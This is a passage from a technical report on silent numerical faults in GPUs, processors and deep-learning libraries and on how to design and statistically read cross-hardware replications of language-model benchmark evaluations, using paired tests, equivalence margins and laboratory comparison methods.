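*PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, a post by PyTorch's developers, reports that multiplying the one-by-one matrices 1.0 and 1.0001 on an Ampere GPU returned 1, while multiplying the same numbers as vectors correctly returned 1.0001. Multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix, which should leave it unchanged, could also alter it.

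Running such a program again gave the same answer, and most neural networks trained as well as before, which was NVIDIA's argument for the default. But some of PyTorch's own tests began to fail on the new GPUs, so the developers allowed larger errors in those tests. That was reasonable if the loss of precision was intentional, but it meant that passing the tests no longer showed that a result had FP32 accuracy.

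Users discovered the change by comparing machines. One ran the same calculation on an RTX 3090, an older GTX 1080, a CPU and the numerical library NumPy, and reported that only the RTX 3090 disagreed. Another had no trouble on two older GPUs, and got the correct answer on a machine with an Ampere GPU after moving the calculation to its CPU. In *CPU/GPU results inconsistent with matrix multiplication*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user had ruled out the copying of data to the GPU as the cause. Someone then suggested switching TF32 off, which reduced the error to a reasonable level.

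In these cases the comparison between platforms was stronger evidence than usual, because many of the users knew the right answer. For example, a matrix multiplied by the identity matrix should be unchanged on any processor.

The developers conclude that TF32 benefited most machine-learning programs, but it harmed models that must satisfy exact mathematical conditions, such as physics models that must conserve energy or chemistry models whose predictions must not change when a molecule rotates. NVIDIA itself switched TF32 off in its published code for StyleGAN2-ADA, an image generator. The post also links to a user's question about an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) that rose from 88 to 96 when the GPU changed. That would be a very large gain, but nobody in the post confirms that TF32 caused it.

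PyTorch's documentation for version 1.11 lists TF32 as the default on Ampere GPUs. The developers then made full FP32 the default for matrix multiplication after consulting NVIDIA. MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, part of the medical-imaging library's documentation, dates the change to version 1.12. TF32 remains on by default for convolutions, so an image model run "in FP32" on an NVIDIA GPU may have used TF32 for much of its computation, even in 2026.

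### Silent errors on Apple's GPUs

PyTorch has a separate set of kernels for Apple GPUs, and some of these kernels have returned wrong results without an error message. Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, traced one such fault while training a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network, on a MacBook.

The fault depended on how a matrix was laid out in memory. PyTorch normally stores a matrix row by row. When it transposes a matrix (swaps its rows and columns), it leaves the numbers where they are and changes only the order in which it reads them. Simon had set the first layer's starting weights to a transposed copy of the second layer's, so they weren't stored row by row. Two operations that the training algorithm relied on calculated the right values for such a matrix, but put them in temporary memory and never copied them back to the matrix.

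As a result, the first layer never changed, while the second trained normally. The only symptom was that the training loss stopped improving too early, which looks just like the effect of poorly chosen settings. Simon tried different learning rates, network sizes and loss terms, but every run stalled in the same way. Ordinary gradient checks passed because the gradients were correct.

The training algorithm's internal records were wrong. For each weight, the algorithm keeps a running average of the squared gradient. In the first layer this average was zero, although the gradients were as large as 2.35 million. Because the algorithm divides by the square root of the average, the updates should have been enormous. The weights did not change only because the operation that applies the update had also failed.

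Simon then compared platforms by accident. Suspecting a lack of precision, she switched the calculation to 64-bit floats, and it began to work. But PyTorch doesn't support 64-bit floats on Apple's GPUs, so this had also moved the program to the CPU. The original FP32 version worked on the CPU too, so the processor had made the difference, not the number format. Rewriting the first layer's weights in the normal layout fixed the problem on the GPU, which confirmed the cause without a second machine.

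PyTorch 2.4 fixed the two operations. According to Simon, some random-number operations still had the same fault in version 2.10 on macOS versions before 15.

In a second report from an Apple machine, *MPS (Apple Silicon) backend produces silently incorrect model outputs*, pbalogh ran GPT-2 small on something closer to a benchmark, a standard test from interpretability research (the study of how models work internally). The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

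| | CPU | Apple GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 67.7% | 0.00% |
| Probability of "John" | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | +3.36 | −0.99 |
| Most probable next word | Mary | the |
| Accuracy on the test | 100% | 0% |

The GPU returned ordinary-looking probabilities with no warning, and the user ran about 100 further experiments on the model before discovering the problem. A rounding difference of the usual size could not have caused this, because the gap between the two logits moved by more than 4, compared with 0.125 in the earlier near-tie.

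The fault must also differ from the one Simon traced, because this machine had PyTorch 2.8 and a version of macOS later than 15, both new enough to contain the fixes, and a forward pass does not use the training algorithm. pbalogh blames PyTorch's Apple kernels in general but does not identify the operation, and the evidence is one user's report on one machine. The maintainers of TransformerLens, the interpretability library involved, have had to take the problem into account, and danra (2026) proposed changes to the library as a step towards using Apple's GPU by default once PyTorch contains the necessary fixes.

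The evidence for a loss of accuracy in image recognition is weaker. *Keras on Mac (M4) is giving inconsistent results*, a post on Apple's developer forum, reports that a small network's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, was 92.5% on two different NVIDIA GPUs and 89.3% on a Mac. The difference is 320 of the collection's 10,000 test images, or about eight standard errors if chance in individual answers were the only source of variation. Differences between training runs would add to the uncertainty. The Mac gave 89.3% with two separate machine-learning libraries, JAX and TensorFlow, but this doesn't rule out a software fault, because both would run on Apple's Metal software. The user who wrote the post suspects Metal, but nobody in the post establishes the cause.

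### Vanishing small numbers on AMD's MI200

The matrix units in AMD's MI200 (CDNA 2) GPUs treat FP16 subnormals (values below about 0.00006) as zero. The sum of 1,000 products of 0.00003 and 1 should be 0.03, but these units return 0.

The error is the same in every run and always moves the affected inputs towards zero. According to PyTorch's documentation, some models may fail to converge when they train in FP16 on these processors. The documentation doesn't describe how the error was discovered, so this case can't count as a success for comparison between platforms. A comparison would show the difference, though, because no other AMD GPU that PyTorch supports behaves this way.

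PyTorch's remedy is to convert the FP16 inputs to BF16, which loses some precision, and then convert the result back. By default it does this only in the backward pass of training, which calculates the gradients, where subnormal numbers are more common. A benchmark run has no backward pass, so evaluating a model in FP16 on an MI200 discards these small numbers unless the user changes a setting. The effect on scores is unknown, but it is probably small for models whose weights and activations are mostly well above 0.00006 in magnitude.

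The newer MI300 rounds TF32 sums down, and PyTorch puts the error on NVIDIA's GPUs at roughly a third to a half of the MI300's.

### CRADLE: searching for faults by comparison

In all these cases, people found the fault by accident. In *CRADLE*, Pham, Lutellier and colleagues (2019) deliberately looked for faults by running the same trained networks on several deep-learning libraries. Their comparison addressed a basic difficulty in testing such libraries, that nobody knows in advance exactly what numbers a network should produce. A fault may change the output without crashing the program, and repeating the test gives the same wrong output.

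They used Keras, which at the time could pass a network to any of three libraries: Google's TensorFlow, Microsoft's CNTK and the University of Montreal's Theano. This kept the network, its weights and its inputs the same while the code that did the arithmetic changed. The method has two stages:

1. Run each input on two libraries and measure how far the outputs disagree. For a classifier, CRADLE compares how highly each library ranks the correct label, so that harmless rounding differences don't count as faults.
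2. If the disagreement is large, compare the outputs of each layer in turn. Rounding differences tend to grow gradually through a network, so a layer where the disagreement jumps is a likely place for the fault.

Using 30 trained networks and 11 datasets, CRADLE found 104 distinct inconsistencies and 12 bugs, and it identified relevant functions in the code for every inconsistency. This shows that deliberately comparing software can find faults that the libraries' own tests missed. However, Keras prepared every network, so an error in Keras that affected all three libraries equally would have produced no disagreement for CRADLE to detect.

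If the differences come from ordinary rounding, there is no faulty operation for the second stage to locate. This is probably why the similar search in *The Silent Hyperparameter* found no single layer responsible.

### Defective individual chips

A fault can also affect a single chip rather than every chip of the same design. In 2021, engineers at two companies that run very large numbers of computers reported that some of their processors produced wrong results without any sign of failure.

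In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google described "mercurial cores", individual processor cores that occasionally return wrong results. They estimated that there were a few for every several thousand machines. One core made a consistent mistake in encryption. Decrypting on the same core reversed the mistake and recovered the original text, so a test that did both steps on that core would have passed. Decrypting on any other core produced gibberish.

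In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Meta traced missing files in a database to a single processor core. The core computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it calculated 1.1⁵² correctly. Another program used such results to work out file sizes and skipped any file whose size came out as zero. Meta tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors.

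Factory tests had missed these chips. Repeats on the same core may also miss such a defect if it produces the same wrong result each time, as in the encryption example, while a defect that depends on temperature or load may look like ordinary random error. Unlike with the Pentium fault, a second processor of the same model is enough to expose the error, because the two are unlikely to share the defect.

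In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues compared training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent errors. They made the calculations deterministic, so that any difference had to come from the hardware. Most of the errors in individual operations and gradients were small, but they could still change the final weights, and on some machines they caused sudden spikes in the loss.

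Faulty parts other than the processor can cause similar errors. After the Pentium affair, Nicely found more than fifty more machine errors, mostly caused by defective memory and disks. In several cases, he suspected an error only because a second machine had given a different result.

### How each fault came to light

| Fault | First warning | What the comparison contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium division | Intel's tests and, separately, a different sum on a 486 | Exposed the fault to Nicely and located it |
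| Approximate top-k on TPUs | Users' complaints | Confirmed that the same code worked on CPUs |
| TF32 default | Users' comparisons with CPUs and older GPUs | Exposed it |
| Frozen weights on Apple's GPU | Training that stalled | Showed that the processor mattered |
| GPT-2 on Apple's GPU | Not reported | Showed the size of the error, but not its cause |
| Subnormals on the MI200 | Not reported | Shows the difference from other AMD GPUs |
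| Library bugs found by CRADLE | Deliberate comparison | Exposed the bugs and narrowed down their location |
| Meta's defective core | Missing files | Tied the error to one core |

Comparing results revealed a fault when it was repeatable and much larger than rounding error, and when someone was looking at the numbers themselves. Nicely had a sum that should have matched to many digits, and the TF32 users had matrices that should not have changed. People noticed Anthropic's fault by reading the answers. It was intermittent, and its effects were scattered through fluent text, which a benchmark scores only as right or wrong.

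The list can't show how common such faults are, because it contains only those that somebody noticed and reported. Very few of them were first noticed through a difference between two benchmark scores. The gap on Fashion-MNIST is a possible example, but its cause is unknown. The clearest example is the 16.6-point gap on GSM8K from the previous section, but software settings caused it.

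## How is a cross-hardware replication designed and read?

Most of the comparisons that exposed the faults above were accidental. In a planned replication, the evaluator changes only the platform, measures how much the results vary when nothing changes, and decides in advance how large a difference would matter. The evaluator also compares single operations and logits as well as scores, because they reveal many faults with far less data than scores do.

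### A procedure

1. Save the weights, and save the prompts as lists of token numbers instead of text. Record a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for each file, and check it on every platform.
2. Write out every decoding setting, including penalties, stop tokens and the length limit, so that no backend fills in a default of its own.
3. Save the raw answers from all platforms and mark them with one copy of the marking program on one machine.
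4. Run the evaluation several times on the first platform with a fixed batch size, to measure run error.
5. Change one factor at a time (GPU model, manufacturer, number format, backend or batch size), returning to the first platform before each change.
6. Test combinations of factors that are likely to interact.
7. Compare single operations, then logits, then marks, using limits set before the runs.

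The repeats in step 4 show how many flips occur with no change of platform. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 benchmark questions using eight H100 GPUs. Running the same command again changed 1.31% of the marks, and moving to A100s changed 2.73%. Without the repeat, an evaluator might have blamed the A100s for all of the flips seen after the move, although about half as many occurred with no change of hardware.

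Repeats within each environment can also expose a fault directly. Coakley and colleagues did not know about the cuDNN bug when they chose their example programs. They discovered it by running one program several times in several software environments with everything else controlled.

### Confounders

Two platforms can receive different prompts even when the evaluator uses the same script. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared A100, L40S and H100 GPUs running identical software. The prompt template for one model, Llama-3.2-3B, inserts the current date, so when a set of runs continued past midnight, some runs had a different date in their prompts. This produced differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts in cases that otherwise had none. It also made repeat runs on one GPU appear to vary.

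Cooper and colleagues kept the date constant across all their reported experiments. The error would have been harder to notice in ordinary BF16 runs, where 31% to 87% of that model's answers differed between GPUs anyway. Comparing the hashes of the token lists would reveal it before the model ran.

Other differences can enter after the prompt:

- A setting may not reach every kernel. Cooper and colleagues switched TF32 off in PyTorch, but kernels written in Triton still used it unless each multiplication requested full precision. The error against a 64-bit reference was about 160 times as large with TF32.
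- Automatic tuning may choose different kernels. The same search picked the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single A100 changed its choice for one of the nine.
- The marking program may fail. Kübler and colleagues left out a mathematics benchmark for a 70-billion-parameter model because a parsing mismatch gave even the baseline a score near zero. Two platforms would agree almost perfectly on such a test.
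- A slower platform may reach a time limit and return unfinished answers, which the marking program counts as wrong.

Backend defaults such as an extra start token belong on the same list. An evaluator who wants to know how a product behaves for its users may leave these defaults in place, but the comparison then measures the whole product instead of isolating its arithmetic.

### Changing one factor, then two

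Changing one factor at a time shows which change moved the result, provided that the factors act independently. A factorial design, which runs every combination, can test this. The GSM8K scores of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in *The Silent Hyperparameter* form a small example:

| | transformers | Ollama | Effect of changing backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 78.47 | 61.87 | −16.60 |
| L40 | 78.01 | 61.71 | −16.30 |
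| Effect of changing GPU | −0.46 | −0.16 | |

The interaction is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here it is 0.30 points, or four questions out of 1,319, so the separate effects of backend and GPU predict the combined result well.

AMD's processors show why an evaluator may need to compare hardware in more than one number format. The MI200 loses very small inputs in FP16 but not in BF16, and the MI300's downward rounding affects TF32. An evaluator who compared AMD with NVIDIA only in BF16 would miss the MI200's problem and could not measure the MI300's. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) cites evidence from training that the effects of different sources of nondeterminism do not simply add up.

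A full factorial design with three GPUs, three formats, three backends and two batch sizes has 54 combinations, while changing one factor at a time takes eight. A reasonable compromise is to run those eight and then all nine pairs of GPU and format, since the known hardware faults depend on how those two factors combine.

Changing the manufacturer always changes the low-level software as well as the chip. If results differ between NVIDIA and AMD hardware, the evaluator still has to find out whether the chip or its software caused the difference.

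Changing the backend can help locate a problem. When Kübler and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 4-bit weights on vLLM, its score fell from 57.15% to 17.70%. They checked some of the model's answers with the transformers library and found a much smaller drop, which suggested a bug in vLLM. This is an unusually clear case of a problem first showing up in a benchmark score.

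### Comparing operations, logits and marks

| What to compare | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One operation on identical inputs | Faulty arithmetic, or a format that the software changed silently | Faults in prompts, token choice or marking |
| Logits at each position of the same text | Any fault that changes the model's calculation | Faults in how the backend chooses tokens |
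| Marks on each question | Anything that affects the score | Small errors, and larger ones that rarely change a mark |

For the first comparison, Cooper and colleagues generated random matrices on a CPU from a fixed seed and copied them to each GPU, so every GPU started with the same bits. They included the matrix shapes used for reading a prompt, when the backend processes many tokens at once, and for writing an answer token by token. With FP32 arithmetic in NVIDIA's standard library, none of the seven cases gave the same bits on all three GPUs. The largest differences were only about five millionths of the output's scale.

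Bitwise differences between outputs are therefore not evidence of a fault. To look for bias, the evaluator should compare each output with a 64-bit result and average the signed errors. Truncation errors can cancel in that average, so a second average should count errors towards zero as negative and errors away from zero as positive.

A single multiplication of 32 rows by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gives 131,072 outputs. If their errors were independent, an average error of 1% of their standard deviation would be 3.6 standard errors from zero. The errors are not fully independent because the outputs share inputs, so using several random matrices is safer and still takes only seconds.

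The evaluator next compares logits, because small errors may grow as they pass through the layers. The evaluator gives both platforms the same text and records the logits at every position, so the inputs stay equal even where the platforms would have chosen different tokens. The text should be fed in both all at once and one token at a time, because a backend uses different kernels for processing a prompt and generating tokens.

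Cooper and colleagues instead used the model's own answers and compared logits only up to the first token that differed. This method needs no special software, but in BF16 the answers diverged after an average of 65 to 208 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark, and the rest of each answer could not be used in the comparison. They measured the margin, which is the gap between the top two logits, and how far it shifted between GPUs. The median shift was 0.063 in BF16 and less than 0.00004 with FP32 arithmetic. Where two BF16 answers first differed, the median margin was 0.125, the same as the gap in the "know" and "have" example.

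About 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1. For smaller margins the share fell in proportion, so a tenth of the numerical error causes about a tenth of the swaps. Cooper and colleagues estimated the chance of a swap at each token as

p = ½ × P(margin < size of shift)

The factor of one half is included because only a shift in one direction reverses the order. An answer of L tokens then has a 1 − (1 − p)^L chance of changing somewhere. In the 18 cases with any measured divergence, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5. Logits can therefore be used to estimate roughly how often texts will differ, but not how the scores will change.

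Logits are much more sensitive to bias than marks are. Suppose a fault lowers the top token's margin by 0.01 at every position, and ordinary rounding adds a random shift with a standard deviation of 0.1. Comparing logits at about 800 positions would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% level, or a few times as many positions if neighbouring ones have similar errors. Without the random shift, the same bias would change the chosen token at only one or two positions in a thousand, and most of those changes would not affect the mark.

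The more detailed comparisons also help locate the source of a difference. Cooper and colleagues used kernels designed to add in the same order on every GPU and found one remaining swap among 381,426 tokens generated for GSM8K. They traced it to the attention calculation in the model's first layer, where the H100's result differed by about 0.00000006. The final answer was the same on all three GPUs.

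Comparing operations or raw logits would not have exposed Ollama's repetition penalty, which acts after the model produces its logits. A replication therefore also needs to compare scores and the answers themselves. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, the DeepSeek model's answers on GPQA were over 9,000 tokens shorter on average with Ollama than with transformers. A difference like that needs an explanation whether or not the score changes.

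### Setting a tolerance: the climate modellers' test

Climate scientists face the same problem when they move a model to a new supercomputer. Rounding differences grow until the simulated weather is completely different, but the climate should stay the same. Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research used to run a simulation of about 400 years on the new machine and ask a senior colleague whether it looked right. Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced this with a statistical test:

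1. On a trusted machine, they simulated one year 151 times, changing the starting temperatures by about 10⁻¹⁴ each time.
2. They averaged 120 variables over the globe and the year, and converted them into uncorrelated combinations called principal components. They used the first 50.
3. They ran the model three times on the new machine.
4. The machine failed if at least three of the same components lay more than two standard deviations from the trusted average in at least two of the three runs.

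The rule requires repetition because some components will look unusual by chance. About 4.6% of normally distributed values lie beyond two standard deviations, so a healthy run should have about two such components out of 50. The chance that a given component is that far out in at least two of three runs is 0.6%, and the chance that this happens to three or more of the 50 is about 0.4%. Baker and colleagues estimated a false-alarm rate of 0.5% by simulation.

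They then tried the test on changes whose effects they thought they knew. Five harmless changes, such as using a different compiler, all passed. Of 11 changes that should have altered the climate, ten failed, with between 9 and 45 components out of range. The eleventh passed because it mainly affected small-scale extremes, which disappear in a global annual average. A benchmark score is also an average, so it can hide a fault that damages only very long answers or one kind of question.

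Evaluators could copy these controls by deliberately switching on TF32 or a mild repetition penalty and checking whether their comparison detects the change. If it doesn't, finding no difference on a new platform is weak evidence that there is none.

Baker and colleagues also tested nine set-ups on eight other machines, one of which ran the model with two compilers. Six set-ups passed, and three failed narrowly, with four or five components out of range. When the researchers ran more tests on two of those three, some passed and some failed. The small temperature changes on one machine may not have captured all the harmless variation between machines. Similarly, a tolerance based only on repeat runs on one GPU would be too narrow for comparing GPUs.

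The pattern of failures helped to locate errors. An early version of the test failed decisively on one machine, Mira, and passed on all the others. The cause was an error in the cloud code that appeared only on computers that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. In another case, a new version of the sea-ice code failed on every machine, which suggested that the error was in the code. Finding the cause can still be hard. *Finding the Root Causes of Statistical Inconsistency in Community Earth System Model* calls detection only the first step in a program with millions of lines.

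*Nine time steps* describes a later, much faster version of the climate test, which compares the simulated atmosphere after nine steps of the model instead of a simulated year. Comparing logits before the answers diverge also saves time.

### A paired test for the marks

The model answers the same questions on both platforms, so the evaluator should compare the results question by question. McNemar's test (1947) does this using only the questions on which the results differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes the idea as checking whether a change fixes more cases than it breaks.

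Let *b* be the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and *c* the number that changed from wrong to right. If neither platform is better, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The two-sided p-value is the chance that *b* + *c* coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as *b* and *c*.

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Qwen3 30B answered 90 of 198 GPQA questions correctly with transformers (45.5%) and 82 with SGLang (41.4%). These two scores don't determine how many answers flipped. The flip counts below and the larger benchmark in the last column are invented to show why the number of flips matters.

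| | 198 questions, flips both ways | 198 questions, losses only | 1,980 questions, flips both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 72 | 82 | 720 |
| Lost (b) | 18 | 8 | 180 |
| Gained (c) | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong on both | 98 | 108 | 980 |
| Drop in score | 4.0 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| p-value | 0.185 | 0.008 | 0.000002 |

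A test that treated the two scores as independent would give a p-value of about 0.42 for both of the smaller examples, but the paired test distinguishes them. Chance could plausibly explain 18 answers lost and 10 gained. Eight lost and none gained would be hard to explain by chance, even though the score falls by the same amount. With ten times as many questions and flips in the same proportions as in the first example, the shift would be real beyond reasonable doubt.

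The first pattern resembles a real GPQA result in *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), which compared ways of using a second model to revise an answer. There were ten flips one way and four the other, a difference of 3 points (p = 0.18).

The standard error in the table comes from the flips. For N questions it is

√( [ (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)² ] / N )

More flips make a shift of a given size harder to detect. If a share *f* of the marks flips, detecting a shift of *d* with 80% probability at the two-sided 5% level takes about 7.8 × f/d² questions. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 2,100 questions at the 2.7% flip rate that Kübler and colleagues saw on the A100, and about 11,000 at the 14% rate in the first column.

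Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they want to know whether a faster version of a model is worse than the original. A two-sided test is better for comparing two ordinary platforms, because the error could be on either one. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for scores that are not simply right or wrong, such as averages over several sampled answers.

The number of flips alone is a poor measure of damage. In the same experiments, an 8-bit version of the model flipped 8.7% of the marks with no detectable loss. Another version, which stored its attention data in 8 bits, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points (p = 0.00002).

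Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions that rarely flip. They ran the original model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 5,604 questions received the same mark every time. The remaining questions accounted for 89% of the flips caused by the 8-bit attention data and 86% of those caused by 4-bit weights. Dropping the stable questions saves time when testing many platforms, but a severe fault could also cause wrong answers to questions that the model normally always gets right, so a sample of those should stay in.

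### Showing that two platforms agree

The first column's 95% interval runs from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9, so the data are compatible with both no shift and a serious one. A p-value of 0.185 therefore does not show that the two platforms are equivalent.

Unlike a standard significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the difference is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing the results, the evaluator chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be harmless. The evaluator then tests whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain larger than the margin. Doing both tests at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

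For the move from H100s to A100s, Kübler and colleagues report a gain of 0.14 points with a standard error of 0.10, which gives a 90% interval from −0.02 to 0.30 points. This establishes that the two platforms are equivalent within a margin of 0.5 points, but not within 0.25 points. In the invented first example, the 90% interval runs from a loss of 8.4 points to a gain of 0.3 points. That result establishes neither a difference nor equivalence within a margin of 1 point, so 198 questions were too few.

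If the true difference is zero, a replication needs about 8.6 × *f*/*m*² questions for an 80% chance of passing, where *f* is the fraction of marks that flip and *m* is the margin. If 14% of marks flip, 198 questions could support a margin of only about 8 points, which is too wide for comparing models a point or two apart.

The margin should depend on the decision the results will inform. An evaluator comparing two models that differ by 2 points might allow a margin of half a point. A wider margin may be harmless if the score is far from any threshold that matters.

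### Correcting for many comparisons

*The Silent Hyperparameter* uses five backends, five models and four benchmarks, which allow 100 comparisons with the reference. Even if every backend were sound, about five of these comparisons would have p-values below 0.05. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Even with only 20 comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.0025, so the eight one-way flips, with a p-value of 0.008, would no longer count as significant.

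That is a high price if the evaluator only wants to know whether a platform is sound overall. Kübler and colleagues offer three ways of combining several benchmarks into one test:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks. It works best for a fault that lowers every score a little.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the most convincing loss and uses simulated coin tosses to see how often chance alone would produce one as convincing. This suits a fault that affects a single benchmark.
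- Fisher's method combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks, and is a compromise between the other two.

They raise an alarm if any of the three tests gives a p-value below the threshold. With a 5% threshold for each test, the chance of a false alarm could be as high as 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations. The result can depend on which test is used. For a version with 8-bit weights, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21 and the other two gave about 0.01. An evaluator who picked the test after seeing these p-values could reach either conclusion, so the choice of test belongs in the plan.

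A borderline result is a good reason to run a second experiment on new questions, with that one comparison specified in advance.

### Lessons from laboratories, and how many platforms to use

Chemists and engineers have long sent identical samples to several laboratories to compare their results. In 1959 W. J. Youden, of the US National Bureau of Standards, published a simple graph for reading such trials. The bureau's successor, NIST, still recommends it (NIST, 2023). In a common version, described in IUPAC's *Youden plot*, each laboratory measures each of two different samples once, and its two results become the coordinates of a point.

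A laboratory with a biased instrument tends to get results that are too high on both samples or too low on both. According to MedCalc, a point far from the centre but near the 45-degree line therefore indicates a large systematic error, and a point far from the line indicates a large random error. NILU's *Youden plots* notes that if all the errors are random, the points scatter evenly over the four quadrants.

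Results from different backends can be read the same way. The table shows each backend's GSM8K score on the H100 relative to the median of the six backends, with two models as the two samples.

| Backend | DeepSeek 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers | +0.23 | +0.04 |
| llama.cpp | 0 | −0.04 |
| LMDeploy | −4.70 | +0.34 |
| Ollama | −16.37 | −9.89 |
| SGLang | 0 | +0.04 |
| vLLM | +0.08 | −0.34 |

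Ollama scores far too low on both models, which is a sign of bias. LMDeploy scores low on only one, because it added the extra start token every time for that model only. A chemist would attribute this pattern to random error, so repeat runs are needed to tell such a fixed effect from chance. Two random halves of one benchmark would match Youden's similar samples more closely.

How many platforms to test depends on the purpose. NIST distinguishes between measuring systematic differences among a fixed set of laboratories and estimating the variation across a population of them. Someone who wants to know whether an A100 and an H100 agree needs only those two. Someone who wants to put an error bar on a score for "platforms in general" needs many more. Suppose the scores on several platforms have a standard deviation of 1 point. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation would be:

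| Platforms tested | Interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 to 32 points |
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 points |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 points |
| 8 | 0.7 to 2.0 points |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 points |

An evaluator can learn almost nothing about the variation between platforms from only two or three of them. Coakley and colleagues mention that international bodies in analytical chemistry recommend at least eight laboratories, and they suggest a similar strategy for machine learning without settling on a number. With eight platforms, the evaluator could estimate the standard deviation between platforms to within about a factor of two. Run error and flips also contribute to the observed spread, so the evaluator has to subtract their share of the variance before making this estimate.

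These intervals assume that platforms are a random sample with normally distributed errors. But in the known faults, most platforms agree closely and one is far off. The chance of including a bad platform therefore matters more for finding such a fault than the standard deviation does. If one platform in ten had a fault, eight chosen at random would have a 57% chance of including at least one faulty platform, and it would take 22 to reach 90%. Eight NVIDIA GPUs running the same backend would offer much less protection than eight platforms chosen at random, because a fault in that backend would affect all eight.

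## Which platform is right, and can all of them be wrong?

If two platforms give different results, at least one result differs from the exact answer, but the comparison doesn't show which. If they agree, that is strong evidence that the result is correct only if the platforms would fail independently.

Suppose two platforms each have a 1% chance of an independent fault, and there is a 0.5% chance of a fault in a part they share. Independent faults alone would affect both platforms only 0.01% of the time, but the shared part raises the chance that both are wrong to about 0.51%. Adding a third platform with the same part only lowers the chance that all are wrong to 0.50%. A shared fault is also harder to notice because it can produce the same wrong number on every platform, whereas independent faults would usually produce different ones.

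### What platforms have in common

Platforms with different names can do the same arithmetic. Khattak and Mikaitis found only three designs for multiplying 16-bit numbers among ten NVIDIA GPUs:

- V100
- A100, A2, A30, L40S and RTX 1000 Ada
- H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000

Yuan and colleagues compared the A100 with the L40S, so their experiment could change the order of addition but not the arithmetic inside the matrix unit. All three designs also truncate when they return an FP32 result, so moving a run to another GPU on the list could not test whether truncation had biased a score. AMD's MI100, which rounds to nearest, would be a better choice.

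An experiment by Cooper and colleagues shows how misleading a match between two such GPUs can be. They ran nine matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using three kinds of arithmetic. The table gives the errors relative to 64-bit floating point (FP64), as fractions of the output's scale.

| Arithmetic | Multiplications identical on all three GPUs | Error against FP64 | Time relative to FP32 |
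|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 following IEEE 754 | 9 of 9 | 0.0000048 | 1 |
| TF32 | 0 of 9 | 0.00076 | 0.42 |
| Three-pass TF32 | 0 of 9 | 0.00000093 | 1.45 |

With TF32, the A100 and the L40S gave bit-identical results on all nine multiplications. An evaluator with only those two GPUs would have seen perfect agreement between results about 160 times less accurate than FP32. Three-pass TF32, which does extra multiplications to recover the lost digits, was the most accurate of the three methods, but its results never matched on all three GPUs.

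Different platforms can also share software. Cooper and colleagues ran seven FP32 multiplications through NVIDIA's standard library on an A100 and an H100. Three gave identical bits on both because the library happened to choose the same kernel. The number format can also be a shared cause of error, as in the GPT-2 training failure that Qiu and Yao traced to BF16 rounding.

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* contrasts physical wear in hardware, which affects separate machines independently, with design faults in software. Duplicate hardware therefore protects well against wear, but duplication doesn't necessarily protect against design faults. The defective processor cores at Google and Meta resemble worn parts, while the Pentium's fault was in its design.

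### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Using different software on each platform should make shared faults less likely. Engineers have tried this since the late 1970s under the name N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a voting program takes the majority result. The Airbus A310 used a two-program version to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If the outputs differed by more than a set threshold for long enough, the system disconnected. It did not have to determine which program was right, because the aircraft could fly and land safely without it.

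Other engineers went further and proposed testing safety-critical programs by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output on which the versions agreed. This would avoid having to work out the correct answers, but it assumes that the two versions rarely make the same mistake.

Knight and Leveson tested a version of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at two American universities the specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote 27 programs and were told not to discuss them with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests before entering the experiment, so that a common set would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

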